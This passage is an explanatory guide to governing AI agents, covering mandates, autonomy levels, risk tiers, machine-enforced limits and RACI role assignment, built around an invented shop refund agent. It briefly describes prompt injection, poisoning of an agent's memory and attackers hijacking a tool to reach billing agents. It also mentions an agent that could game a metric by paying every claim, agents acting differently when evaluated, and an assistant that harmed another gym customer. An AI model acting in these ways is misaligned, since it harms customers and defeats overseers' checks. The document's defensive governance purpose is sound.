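# Operational Guidelines and Human Roles for AI Agents, from Design to Monitoring

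## What AI agents are and why their use needs rules and named people

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal a person has set. The agent uses the text the model produces to act in other systems, for example by looking up or changing a record, sending an email or paying out money. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and handle office routines. Any organisation that uses them has to decide what each agent may do and who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

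There is no agreed boundary between agents and other software. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges this and instead describes features that agents commonly share, such as planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps with some independence. An earlier paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the harder its goals are, the more complicated its surroundings, the better it copes with surprises and the less help it needs. A manager classifying a project will probably find the test in the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) more useful, which is whether people can define success without specifying every step. If someone can specify every step beforehand,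 ordinary automation will do the job and is usually safer and easier to maintain.

### The parts of an agent

For example, suppose an online shop uses a refund agent that handles 2,000 requests a day. The agent reads orders, issues refunds and writes to customers. A customer writes that her kettle arrived with a cracked lid and asks for a refund.

IMDA counts eight parts in an agent, and all of them are used before the customer gets an answer. The model reads her message and works out what she is asking for. The shop's instructions, written in plain language, set out the agent's job, its tone and the returns policy. Memory supplies details missing from the message, such as the photograph of the lid she sent two days ago. In planning, the model produces a series of steps: find the order, check the delivery date, compare the claim with the policy, pay, and write back. The agent carries these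 out through tools, in this case a search of the order database, a connection to the payment system and an email account. Protocols are standard ways for an agent to communicate with its tools and with other agents. The Model Context Protocol, from the AI company Anthropic, is a protocol for communicating with tools.

Those six parts let the agent issue the refund, and the other two keep the agent within set limits. Controls include access controls (the agent can open orders but not staff records); guardrails, which automatically check what the agent is about to do or has just done; and requirements that a person approve an action. Logging and monitoring record each step, and the shop needs that record to find out later why the customer was refunded twice. IMDA added controls and logging to its core parts only in version 1.5, which drew on feedback from more than 60 companies.

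The shop could also split the job among several agents, such as one that writes to customers and one that makes payments. Much of the appeal is that each agent then needs fewer tools and narrower permissions. But the agents have to pass information to each other, and their actions can conflict. In IMDA's example, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks any above a certain amount.

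### Action space and autonomy

An agent's action space is everything its tools and its permissions on them allow it to do. Its autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach its goal, without a person's approval. IMDA treats the two separately, which is useful because an organisation can change one without changing the other.

An agent's action space depends on which systems it can reach (a sealed-off test environment, the organisation's own databases, outside services) and on whether it can only read there or also change things. The refund agent reads orders inside the shop, but it also moves money and sends messages to people outside it. Some agents can use a whole computer and browser to do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing, so their action space is very hard to list.

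Even a complete list of an agent's tools can mislead. The World Economic Forum uses the term "authority" where IMDA uses "action space", and it includes the power to represent the organisation and, if explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. An agent with access to email but not to payments can still promise a customer a refund. That promise may cost the shop as much as the refund itself, or at least start an argument about whether the shop has to honour it.

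An agent's autonomy depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An agent told to follow the returns procedure line by line has little autonomy, while one told to settle each complaint fairly has a great deal. Autonomy is separate from access to systems. An agent could be free to investigate a claim by any method but be unable to pay anyone, and another could have full access to the payment system but follow a rigid procedure.

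For the involvement of people, IMDA sets out four levels, with a reference to work from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University:

- "Agent proposes, human operates": a person reviews and approves every action. The refund agent drafts the payment and the reply, and an employee releases both.
- "Agent and human collaborate": the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before it pays. An employee can also pause it or take over at any time.
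- "Agent operates, human approves": the agent stops only at critical steps or failures, such as a refund above a set amount.
- "Agent operates, human observes": the agent waits for nobody, though employees may audit its actions afterwards.

An approver is the person who must accept or reject an action, and a checkpoint is the point at which the agent must wait for that decision. Collaboration and approval at critical steps have similar descriptions but lead to very different numbers of approvals in the shop. If every payment counts as a significant step, employees could face up to 2,000 approvals a day; if only large refunds count, they would face a fraction of that. The workload therefore depends mostly on what the shop's written rules define as "significant" or "critical". The shop can also set different levels for different actions, such as letting the agent look up orders freely but requiring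 approval for large payments.

### What can go wrong

IMDA names five harmful outcomes. The shop's agent takes an erroneous action if it refunds the wrong order, and an unauthorised action if it pays a refund above the set amount without waiting for an approver. It acts unfairly if it turns down customers with clumsy English more often than others with the same complaint. It causes a data breach if it puts one customer's address in an email to another. It disrupts connected systems if it repeats a failed payment request so often that the shop's checkout stops working.

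Some of these problems are much easier to notice than others. Customers will complain if they get too little but may not if they get too much. Unfair treatment is even harder to notice, because each refusal may look fine on its own and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them.

A mistake in an early step can also grow as later steps build on it. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that orders far too much or too little because of an invented stock figure. In the shop, the agent might misread an order number, then apply the right policy, pay the right share of the price and write a courteous email, all for someone else's order.

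### Why rules for ordinary software fall short

Agents are software, and the rules organisations already have for software still apply to them. That is a fair objection to writing special rules, but the existing rules miss some things because of how agents work. IMDA calls the underlying risks familiar. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks and not as a separate discipline. Tan Kiat How, a minister of state in Singapore, told parliament on 7 October 2026 that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. But he added that the government was reviewing how to adapt them to greater autonomy, and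 the joint guidance warns that governance designed for human actors does not always carry over to agents.

In an ordinary refund script, a programmer writes the rule, a tester can read it, and the same claim always gets the same answer. The refund agent contains no such rule for a tester to read. Shavit and colleagues define agents as acting "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output involves chance and because the surrounding text or the state of other systems may have changed. Passing a test is therefore evidence of how the agent will behave later, but not a guarantee.

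An agent can also reach its goal in a way that nobody wanted. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited a news report about an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while booking a class for its user. The refund agent could do something similar without malfunctioning. If the shop measures it by how few complaints stay open, it could score well by paying every claim, including dishonest ones.

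Agents' speed also makes them hard to oversee. Two thousand requests a day is one every 43 seconds, day and night, and each involves several actions. The six agencies warn that agents' processes can outpace human monitoring, and IMDA warns that oversight may not catch an unauthorised action before it does harm. Having people approve every action may not fix this, because they tire of alerts and come to trust a system that is usually right.

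Ordinary payment software is far faster than any refund agent, but nobody needs to look at each payment because someone has checked the rule that produces the payments. An agent has no equivalent rule to check, so people have to watch its individual actions, and its speed becomes a problem because there are too many to watch.

The remaining difficulty is that several parties shape each action. IMDA's simplified chain consists of the model's developers, the companies that supply tools, platforms and finished systems, the deployer (the organisation that puts the agent to use, here the shop), and the users. Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show how this complicates responsibility. A user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the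 model more reliable, the company that ran the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have declined to let it spend money, and the airline could have required human consent. Each can blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the purchase.

Real systems also involve parties that the shop may hardly think about. The six agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that connects an outside scheduling component to its support agent without properly reviewing the component's access. An attacker takes over the component, uses permissions that the system checked only at the start, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Afterwards, people may struggle to tell which part or design choice was at fault, particularly if each system keeps its own partial log.

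Shavit and colleagues conclude that at least one human entity, meaning a person, a company or another legal body, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, because otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent the next one. The shop also needs to name a specific person. Otherwise, employees won't know whom to ring when refunds go wrong on a Saturday, and even good rules will be enforced only if somebody happens to do it. The World Economic Forum compares introducing an agent to bringing in a new employee, but adds that agents lack clear legal status, moral responsibility and any reputation to protect. It therefore wants named owners for every deployment. An owner is a person who answers for one agent and accepts the risk that remains after all precautions.

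### The main guidance and its status

Most of the official advice on agents dates from 2026, and none of the four main documents binds anyone.

| Guidance | Issued by | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit and colleagues | OpenAI | December 2023 | White paper; its division of roles is explicitly not prescriptive |
| *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA | Government of Singapore | 22 January 2026; version 1.5 on 20 May, updated 5 June | Voluntary guidance |
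| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Six cyber agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) | 1 May 2026 | Recommendations |
| *AI Agents in Action*, World Economic Forum | World Economic Forum, with the consultancy Capgemini | 26 May 2026 | Voluntary playbook, the last of three papers |

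Some of this guidance is still changing. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, called the framework a living document in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). On 14 October, IMDA then released a starter kit for testing agents, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*. In early November, a minister told parliament that the country was still working on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?'* (2026). The newest edition of the six agencies' advice is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's web version, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and modified in September.

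The documents overlap heavily. Glassman (2026), in *Agentic AI Governance Doesn't Have to Be Complicated*, usefully reduces the field to four questions: what an agent may do, who answers for it, how people can stop it and how the business proves all this. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because IMDA took its distinction between action space and autonomy from an earlier World Economic Forum paper, and both bodies worked largely from the experience of companies and practitioners. They recorded what careful organisations do but did not measure whether those practices work.

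The six agencies are much stricter than the others about which tasks agents should be given. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent reads customers' personal details and pays out money, so a shop that took this advice literally might not use one.

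## What the guidelines should cover and how to set an agent's limits

An organisation's guidelines for agents consist of rules that apply to every agent and a separate mandate for each one. Each mandate defines what that agent may do alone, what it may do with approval and what it may never do. The World Economic Forum makes the same division, but it uses "agent guidelines" only for the organisation-wide rules and calls its version of the mandate an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile.

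Few organisations seem to have written either. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* cites two surveys. One, by the software and AI developer R Systems and the research firm Everest Group, found that 7% of 206 organisations had policies specifically for agents. Another 30% had only a general AI framework or nothing at all, and the remaining 63% presumably had something in between. In the other, by the consultancy McKinsey, only about a third of nearly 500 organisations were taking steps to develop the practices they needed, including controls on agents. Taking steps is a much looser test than having a policy, so the two figures are not really comparable. R Systems and McKinsey both earn money by helping businesses adopt AI, so they benefit from finding a gap. Still, some organisations have not waited for rules. In an earlier McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000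 people, 23% said they were already scaling an agent system somewhere in the business.

### Rules that apply to every agent

The organisation-wide rules can be short. The World Economic Forum wants them to define shared terms, settle who may decide what, explain when an agent is the right tool and set basic safeguards. The Forum links many problems in early pilots to unclear terms and to teams that expected different things. In the shop, for example, a programmer might take "refund approved" to mean that the agent has checked the returns policy, while the customer service team takes it to mean that an employee has agreed.

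The basic safeguards depend on where an agent works. The Forum distinguishes agents that stay inside one organisation, agents from several organisations that meet on one platform, and agents that deal with each other across platforms with no central authority. The refund agent stays inside the shop's own systems as long as it deals with human customers. If customers start sending their own agents to claim refunds, the shop will need a way to check whom those agents represent and what they may agree to.

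The rules should also make clear when an agent needs a mandate, because employees can now build simple agents themselves. The Forum would require a mandate once an agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes actions with serious consequences. For example, a customer service employee who uses a private agent to summarise complaints needs no mandate until she links the agent to the order database.

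Each mandate covers one use, not one piece of software. If the shop uses the same agent for refunds and for suppliers' invoices, the shop needs two mandates. Agents that work together on refunds need only one, which lists each agent's role and tools.

The Forum adds the rule that an agent in such a group can't pass on authority it doesn't have. Suppose one agent writes to customers and asks a second agent to make payments. The second agent may do only what both have permission to do. The shop would have to authorise the writing agent to request refunds up to a certain amount, and the paying agent could not exceed that amount when acting on its requests. Without this rule, anyone who tricked the writing agent could use the full powers of the paying agent.

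### What goes into a mandate

The Forum's profile has seven sections, which the organisation completes as it designs, tests and runs the agent. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a simpler model, a "job description" for agents, in its advice page *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria*. AWS considers a written role the simplest control an agent can have and the one people skip most often. The table compares both models with the eleven things a mandate needs.

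| What a mandate needs | World Economic Forum's profile | AWS's job description |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Mission, with tasks inside and outside its scope | Main purpose, with measurable targets |
| Owner | An owner for the deployment and an owner for the risk | A named individual who keeps the document current |
| Permitted and forbidden actions | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions | Level of autonomy and out-of-scope topics |
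| Data | Classes of data, and what the agent remembers for how long | No separate entry |
| Spending limits | Permission for financial actions, and caps on running costs | No separate entry |
| Checkpoints | A register of consequential events, each with an approver | No separate entry |
| Escalation | Triggers and a route for each event | Procedure for out-of-scope requests, failed tools and uncertain answers |
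| How to stop the agent | Pause, withdrawal of access and safe shutdown | No separate entry |
| Records | Log of actions, incidents and changes | Log of out-of-scope requests |
| Review date | Set dates, plus events that trigger an early review | Every quarter, or when business needs change |
| Retirement | Withdrawal of access and handover of tasks | No separate entry |

AWS gives better guidance on purpose because it insists on measures of success that matter to the business. Its example of what to avoid is a customer support agent that has a target for answering quickly but none for solving problems. For the shop, adding a target for resolved requests would again reward paying every claim, so it also needs to measure how many of its refunds are correct.

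AWS's template is weaker on forbidden actions. Its users list the topics that the agent should avoid, and AWS recommends enforcing that list with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a product it sells. But a refund agent that stays on topic can still pay the wrong person. The Forum's division of actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited is much closer to what the shop needs to decide.

AWS also places agents on a "maturity" scale with five levels: observer, assistant, autonomous, orchestrator and innovator. The labels give people a common vocabulary, but the word "maturity" suggests that every agent should move up the scale. An agent that reports unusual refunds, for example, may be most useful if it does nothing else.

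The entry for data should cover memory as well as access. According to IMDA, an agent is riskier if it can store sensitive information between sessions. The entry for spending has to cover both the money the refund agent pays customers and the cost of running it. The shop pays each time the agent uses the model, so an agent that keeps rethinking the same claim could run up a large bill without issuing a refund. The Forum suggests caps on total spending, on the cost of each task or on how often the agent may act.

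The Forum's register is a good model for checkpoints. Each entry gives the action, why it matters, whether it is reversible, what check it needs, who approves it and where disputes go. For a $300 refund, the shop might write that the money is hard to recover, that a customer service employee must approve the payment and that disputes go to the head of the team.

People tend to forget to plan for an agent's retirement when they launch it. The shop has to withdraw the agent's passwords and access, shut down any automatic processes that start it, and give its unfinished requests to someone. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also advises government bodies to securely decommission an agent's stored data, memory, tools and logs. The shop would first have to decide how long it needs the logs, because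 a customer may dispute a refund months after the agent is retired.

The Forum lets organisations decide how much detail to include in the eleven entries according to the risk. For a small agent, most entries will take a line each.

### Working out how risky an agent is

Before setting limits, the organisation needs to assess what could go wrong and how badly. It should also ask whether the task needs doing. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider dropping low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

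IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and it lists factors for each. Impact depends on how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data and outside systems, how much it can change, and whether the changes can be undone. The refund agent is risky on most of these factors because it pays out money, reads addresses and sends people outside the shop emails that can't be unsent. The range of its actions is less risky because it has a few fixed tools and can't operate a whole computer.

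Likelihood depends on how freely the agent plans its work, how complex the task is, how exposed the agent is to outside systems, whether an outside company supplies or runs it, and how complicated the whole system is. The refund agent follows a returns policy, which lowers the likelihood, but it must also interpret vague complaints and blurry photographs. All its requests come from strangers, and a request could include text that the model mistakes for an instruction, an attack called prompt injection.

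IMDA lists access to outside systems as a factor in both the impact and the likelihood of harm. Such access raises the impact because the agent can do harm outside the organisation, and it raises the likelihood because outsiders can use the same connection to attack the agent.

IMDA recommends threat modelling to find specific dangers. In this method, people work out step by step how an attacker might get in. A related method, taint tracing, follows untrusted data through the system. In the shop, a customer's message goes to the model, and from there it may affect a payment. It may also go into the agent's memory, where a malicious message from one customer could influence how the agent treats the next. The shop would miss this danger if it checked only the payment.

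The factors are more useful for finding something to change than for judging an agent's overall risk, because IMDA doesn't assign them weights or set a maximum total. Two careful teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same agent. An organisation can limit the agent's tools and data to what the task needs (the principle of least privilege). It can also reduce the agent's autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure, or contain the damage by running it in a closed environment and preparing a way to take it offline. Some risk will remain, and the organisation has to decide whether it can accept that risk.

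The World Economic Forum would settle the risk rating only after the designers have specified the agent's tools, permissions and checkpoints. This makes sense because the same model is much less dangerous if it can only read orders than if it can also pay refunds. In practice, the shop will probably make a rough assessment, set limits and then reassess the agent with those limits in place.

### Sorting actions into tiers

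An organization that has given an agent an overall rating still has to decide which of the agent's actions need approval. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent platform, faced this decision when it replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. According to IMDA's case study, Dayos scored every type of ticket before the launch on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

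The scores sorted the tickets into three tiers. The lowest holds about 60% of tickets, including password resets, access requests and questions about a request's status. The agent proposes a solution and the person who sent the ticket confirms it or objects, without an engineer. A reviewer later audits a cross-section of these tickets. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new software releases, though Dayos may reconsider some of those as safeguards improve.

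Dayos says the replacement took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study describes how the company divided the work, but it gives no error rates, so readers can't tell whether that division worked well.

Some actions in Dayos's lowest tier may not belong there. Dayos treats them all as reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset won't recover whatever the impostor has copied. Access requests have the same problem, and it's unclear why they are in the lowest tier when permission changes are in the highest. Anyone who copies the method should check whether they can undo an action's effects as well as the action itself.

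The tiers also work only when severity and reversibility go together, and with refunds they don't. A mistaken refund of $20 does little harm, but the shop will rarely get the money back. IMDA includes payments and messages among its examples of irreversible actions that may need a person's approval. Approving every payment and email would swamp the shop's employees, so it makes more sense to let the agent pay small sums without approval and to limit the total, because even small mistakes become expensive if the agent repeats them all day.

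When an action could have severe consequences, the lack of a human reviewer is a reason not to let the agent take it. A manager under pressure may wrongly conclude that the agent should handle such actions alone because nobody has time to review them.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the agent, should determine when an action needs approval. Dayos only partly follows this advice. Its staff decided which tier each type of ticket belongs to, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each incoming ticket is. If it misjudges one, the ticket could get too little review.

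MSD, the pharmaceutical company known as Merck in the United States and Canada, instead uses levels to decide how to review whole agents. It sorts them into five levels of agency, based on factors such as what they may do, which data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels go to the company's system architects and, where appropriate, to testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and wants it in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy.

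With 75,000 employees, MSD has to decide which proposed agents deserve the most scrutiny, whereas Dayos needed to divide the work of one agent. A large organisation probably needs both methods, but the shop can manage with Dayos's.

### Whether agents should do only low-risk tasks

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would rule out many of these uses at the start, because they want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The dangers they describe include excessive permissions, insecure design, unexpected behaviour and actions that are hard to trace to a cause. They also worry about testing because methods for evaluating the security of agents are still developing, and small changes in wording can affect the results. Agents may also behave differently when someone is evaluating them. The agencies warn that the gaps in these methods make reliable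 validation "nearly impossible", and they want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until the methods improve.

An assessment at launch may not be enough either. In another of the agencies' hypothetical cases, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look normal because they show a trusted agent doing its job.

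IMDA instead asks organisations to weigh the risk against the benefits, limit the agent and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The best argument for this graded approach is that tasks involving sensitive data differ greatly in what the agent can do. Bank of Singapore, for example, has agents that read clients' tax documents and dividend statements and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The agents can't start work on their own or decide anything about a client, and employees check the result. A rule against sensitive tasks would prohibit this along with far more dangerous uses. The data could still leak, though, and even a careful check of the memo would not prevent that.

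The two sides' detailed advice is more similar than their headlines suggest. The cyber agencies also tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require a person's approval where the impact is high, which implies that agents will sometimes do risky things. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and increasing access and autonomy in phases, which sounds much more like Singapore's approach than "only" does. IMDA can also be strict. It advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released with few security controls, in systems that handle sensitive data or payments.

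Australia's government also sees uses for agents beyond trivial work. Digital Watch reports that the Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for government bodies that deploy agents identifies potential benefits in high-volume administration. Many high-volume administrative services handle personal information.

Under the cyber agencies' rule, an organisation that wants an agent to handle money or personal data needs a reason to depart from official advice, while under IMDA's it needs only to satisfy itself that the risk is acceptable. IMDA's rule is easier to abuse, because the people who assess the risk may be the same people who want to launch the agent. But the agencies don't define "low-risk", so a determined team could get around their rule too. Neither document gives evidence that its approach reduces losses.

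The cyber agencies' caution is a good starting point for the shop. The shop could begin with an agent that only drafts refunds while employees make the payments. This reduces the risk but doesn't satisfy the rule on sensitive data. Once the drafts have proved reliable, the shop could let the agent pay small amounts. The World Economic Forum recommends expanding an agent's authority in this way, with the required evidence agreed in advance.

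### Turning a value into a rule

Besides limits on money and access, most guidelines contain values such as fairness, honesty and respect for privacy, which are hard to apply as written. If the shop tells its agent to "treat customers alike", two employees could look at the same pair of refunds and disagree about whether the agent had done so.

The shop can turn the value into a rule by asking what would clearly breach it. If two customers send photographs of the same crack in the same model of kettle, and the one who writes better English gets a larger refund, nearly everyone would call that unfair. The shop can then list what is allowed to affect a refund (the product, its price, the delivery date, the photograph and the returns policy) and what is not (the customer's name, spelling, tone and persistence). The resulting rule is that customers with the same evidence get the same refund.

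A tester can check this by taking an old claim, keeping the facts and the photograph, and rewriting the message several times with different names and better or worse English. If the refunds differ, the agent has broken the rule, either because the model is biased or because it gives different answers to the same message. To find out which, she should also submit the original claim several times unchanged. If those refunds vary just as much, the problem is inconsistency, and the shop could deal with it by having the agent classify the damage and ordinary software calculate the refund. If the refunds vary much more when the English changes, the shop needs to remove a bias.

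The rule is narrower than the value behind it. A blind customer may be unable to photograph the damage, so she has less evidence and could receive less money. Few people would accept that as treating customers alike. The shop could let her describe the damage instead, or send her claim to an employee. It should keep the value beside the rule in its guidelines, so that anyone who notices such a case has grounds for changing the rule.

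Other values can be written as prohibitions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving agents explicit "do-not-do" rules. For honesty, the shop could write "never tell a customer that we have paid before the payment system confirms it", and for privacy, "never put one customer's details in a message to another". Both rules are easy to test, though they cover only part of what people mean by honesty and privacy.

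### Turning a rule into a limit that the machine enforces

An agent can break even a clear rule if the rule exists only in its instructions, because the model may misinterpret it or a malicious message may override it. IMDA therefore prefers limits that work the same way every time, whether or not the model follows its instructions. For example, an organisation can remove an agent's access to a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

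Terminal 3, a Hong Kong privacy technology company, goes unusually far in limiting its payroll agent. The agent manages the monthly calculation and payment of salaries, contributions and expense claims. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out the agent's authority for that run only. It specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the official contribution rates, and the limits and categories for expenses. It also caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin.

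Each action then has to pass through a trusted execution environment, a protected area of computer hardware that keeps data and programs separate from the rest of the system. The hardware checks the action against the credential, blocks anything outside the limits and records the attempt. The agent can't leak names, salaries or bank details because they never leave the protected area. It receives only reference codes for employees and general reasons why a claim needs attention.

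With this arrangement, an attacker who takes control of the agent can't raise the maximum payment by persuading the model. But the hardware enforces whatever figures are in the credential, even if the director enters the wrong contribution rate. A limit on the total transfer also can't, by itself, reveal that one employee received too much and another too little. This description comes from Terminal 3, which sells this kind of technology, and the case study includes no independent test.

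The shop can apply the same idea without special hardware by setting its payment system to reject any refund above $100 unless an employee has recorded an approval. Even if the agent completely misunderstood its instructions, it couldn't issue a $400 refund alone.

Some rules can't work this way. A payment system can compare two numbers, but it can't tell whether two photographs show the same damage. IMDA accepts that model-based safeguards may work best where fixed rules can't describe the problem, and it recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. Designers need to know which limits are less reliable before they choose controls and tests.

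### A mandate for the refund agent

The short mandate below sorts the invented refund agent's 2,000 daily requests by refund size and by whether the customer mentions an injury or a legal claim.

| Entry | The shop's decision |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Settle refund requests correctly under the returns policy and tell customers the result. |
| Owner | One named employee, who signs this mandate. |
| Alone | The agent may read orders, refund up to $100 and write to the customer about the result (about 1,600 requests a day). |
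| With approval | The agent may refund more than $100 and up to $500 after an employee approves the payment (about 360 a day). |
| Passed to a person | An employee handles every refund above $500 and every request that mentions an injury or a legal claim, whatever the sum (about 40 a day). |
| Never | The agent may not pay anyone except the original buyer, promise an unapproved refund, accept legal blame or change its own permissions. |
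| Fairness | Same evidence, same refund. |
| Data | The agent may use the customer's order, delivery record and messages. It may not open staff records or other customers' orders. |
| Spending | The owner sets a daily maximum for refunds without approval and another for the cost of running the agent. |
| Escalation | If the policy doesn't cover a claim, the evidence conflicts or a tool fails, the agent passes the request to an employee. If no approver is available, the payment waits. |
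| Stopping | The monitor on duty can block all payments by the agent at once. Employees take over the open requests. |
| Records | The system keeps the evidence, the sum, the reason and any approval for each request. |
| Review | The owner reviews the mandate every quarter, after a serious mistake, and before any change to the model, tools or limits. |
| Retirement | The shop withdraws all access, hands over open requests and keeps the records for as long as the law requires. |

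The agent handles 80% of requests alone, employees approve another 18%, and the remaining 2% go to a person from the start. These shares depend on how much customers usually claim. A furniture shop with the same limits would send far more work to its employees.

The $100 limit has to apply to the whole order, not to each refund. Otherwise the agent could refund $300 in three parts without approval, either because splitting the refund lets it finish the task or because a customer asked for three separate refunds. The payment system should add up all earlier refunds on the order before it allows another.

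The daily maximum matters too. If all 1,600 unapproved refunds were for $100, the agent would pay out $160,000 in a day without exceeding the limit on any single refund. The owner should set the maximum much closer to what the shop normally refunds in a day, so that a sudden rise stops the payments while someone investigates.

The rule about injuries and legal claims will probably be the hardest to enforce. The customer with the cracked kettle might write that boiling water ran over her hand. Her refund is well below $100, but a person should now handle the request, since a careless reply could admit fault or offend someone who is hurt. The payment system would approve the refund because the amount is small. The shop therefore has to rely on a model to recognise the injury, and customers may describe one without using any obvious word for it. A second automatic check of each message before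 payment would catch some of the cases that the agent misses. The shop could also tell the agent to pass on anything doubtful, but employees would then receive more than 40 requests a day, many of them about minor problems such as a broken lid.

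## Assigning roles inside the organisation

The refund agent's mandate names an owner, but one person can't build the agent, test it, approve its larger payments and watch it all day. Several people have to share that work, and each needs to know where their part ends. Many organisations settle this with a responsibility matrix, a table with activities in the rows and people or teams in the columns. The letter in each cell gives someone's part in the activity:

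- R, for responsible: does the work.
- A, for accountable: approves the work and answers for the result.
- C, for consulted: gives advice before the decision.
- I, for informed: hears about the decision or the result.

People also call the table a RACI matrix, after the initials. A row can usually have several Rs but only one A, so that the accountable person can't shift responsibility to a colleague. If the heads of customer service and IT are both accountable for testing, each may assume that the other has read the results.

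The A should also be a named person, even if a whole team does the work. IMDA is less strict, advising organisations to tie each agent's digital identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A department is enough for tracing where an agent came from, but somebody in it still has to make the decisions.

### Three published ways to divide the work

As an illustration, IMDA's framework divides the work among four groups. Key decision makers, such as board members and department heads, set the goals, decide which uses to permit and choose how the organisation manages risk. Product teams design, build and test the agents, monitor them after release and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum safeguards and regularly attack the organisation's own agents to find weaknesses (red teaming). Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

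This is a reasonable starting point for a large company, but it makes nobody responsible for any particular agent. The product teams also build, test and monitor the same software, so a team facing a deadline has an incentive to pass its own agent.

PwC Singapore, part of the international accounting and consulting network, divides the work differently for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. According to IMDA's case study, three agents work mostly one after another, using standard templates and source material, and produce a draft in seconds. PwC gives four parties a role:

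- The use case owner confirms that the business needs the application, and remains accountable for its responsible use and for human oversight.
- The Technology Risk Management Team helps to assess the risks and advises on controls, access and data sources.
- The AI Factory, an in-house development team, builds and monitors the application. It also manages changes to the model, so that users don't have to.
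- The users and subject specialists treat each result as a first draft, check it and approve it before anyone relies on it.

The named owner is a clear improvement on the four groups. But the risk team only advises, at least in the case study, and the AI Factory still monitors what it built. That probably matters little when a specialist reads every draft, but it would matter much more for the refund agent, which settles most requests before anyone reviews them.

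*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) goes into far more detail. Goujon, the chief technology officer of IBM Consulting France, proposes AAM/5C, a design for large computer systems that agents partly run. The book is conceptual, reports no results and has not been peer reviewed. Its matrix covers 14 activities and has ten columns. Five are for human roles: an Intent Architect sets goals and limits, a Context Guardian looks after the data, a Policy Engineer writes the rules that the machines enforce, a Policy Auditor checks those rules, and a Skills Engineer builds the actions that agents can take. The sixth is for the A2A Mediator, a software agent that helps other agents negotiate. The remaining columns are for the business owner, the heads of information security and data protection, and internal audit.

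| Task | Singapore's four groups | PwC Singapore | AAM/5C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what agents are for | Key decision makers | Use case owner | Intent Architect |
| Building | Product teams | AI Factory | Policy Engineer and Skills Engineer |
| Checking before release | Product teams, with attacks by security | Risk team advises | Policy Auditor co-signs new rules |
| Watching | Product teams | AI Factory | Policy Auditor |
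| Accepting the remaining risk | Nobody in particular | Use case owner, by implication | Business owner |
| Stopping in an emergency | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Intent Architect, Policy Auditor or head of information security |

Of the three, only Goujon specifies who can stop an agent. He also calls for a deputy for every human role. The shop should do the same so that each role is covered when someone is on holiday.

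Some of Goujon's other choices are less convincing. He makes the A2A Mediator accountable for detecting when agents block one another, with the Intent Architect supervising it and the Policy Auditor auditing it. But software can't answer to a board or compensate anyone, so the Intent Architect should be accountable instead. The Skills Engineer both builds and validates new actions, and is accountable for both. Goujon requires two signatures when a new policy goes live, so he makes the Intent Architect and the Policy Auditor both accountable. Two signatures are a good protection against one person's mistake or dishonesty, but the Policy Auditor later audits a policy he helped to approve. Goujon relies on internal audit to check those approvals as well.

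### The refund agent's matrix

The shop needs fewer roles than Goujon's ten but more than IMDA's four groups, so the invented matrix below uses seven. R/A means that the same person or team does the work and answers for it, and a dash means that the role has no part in the activity.

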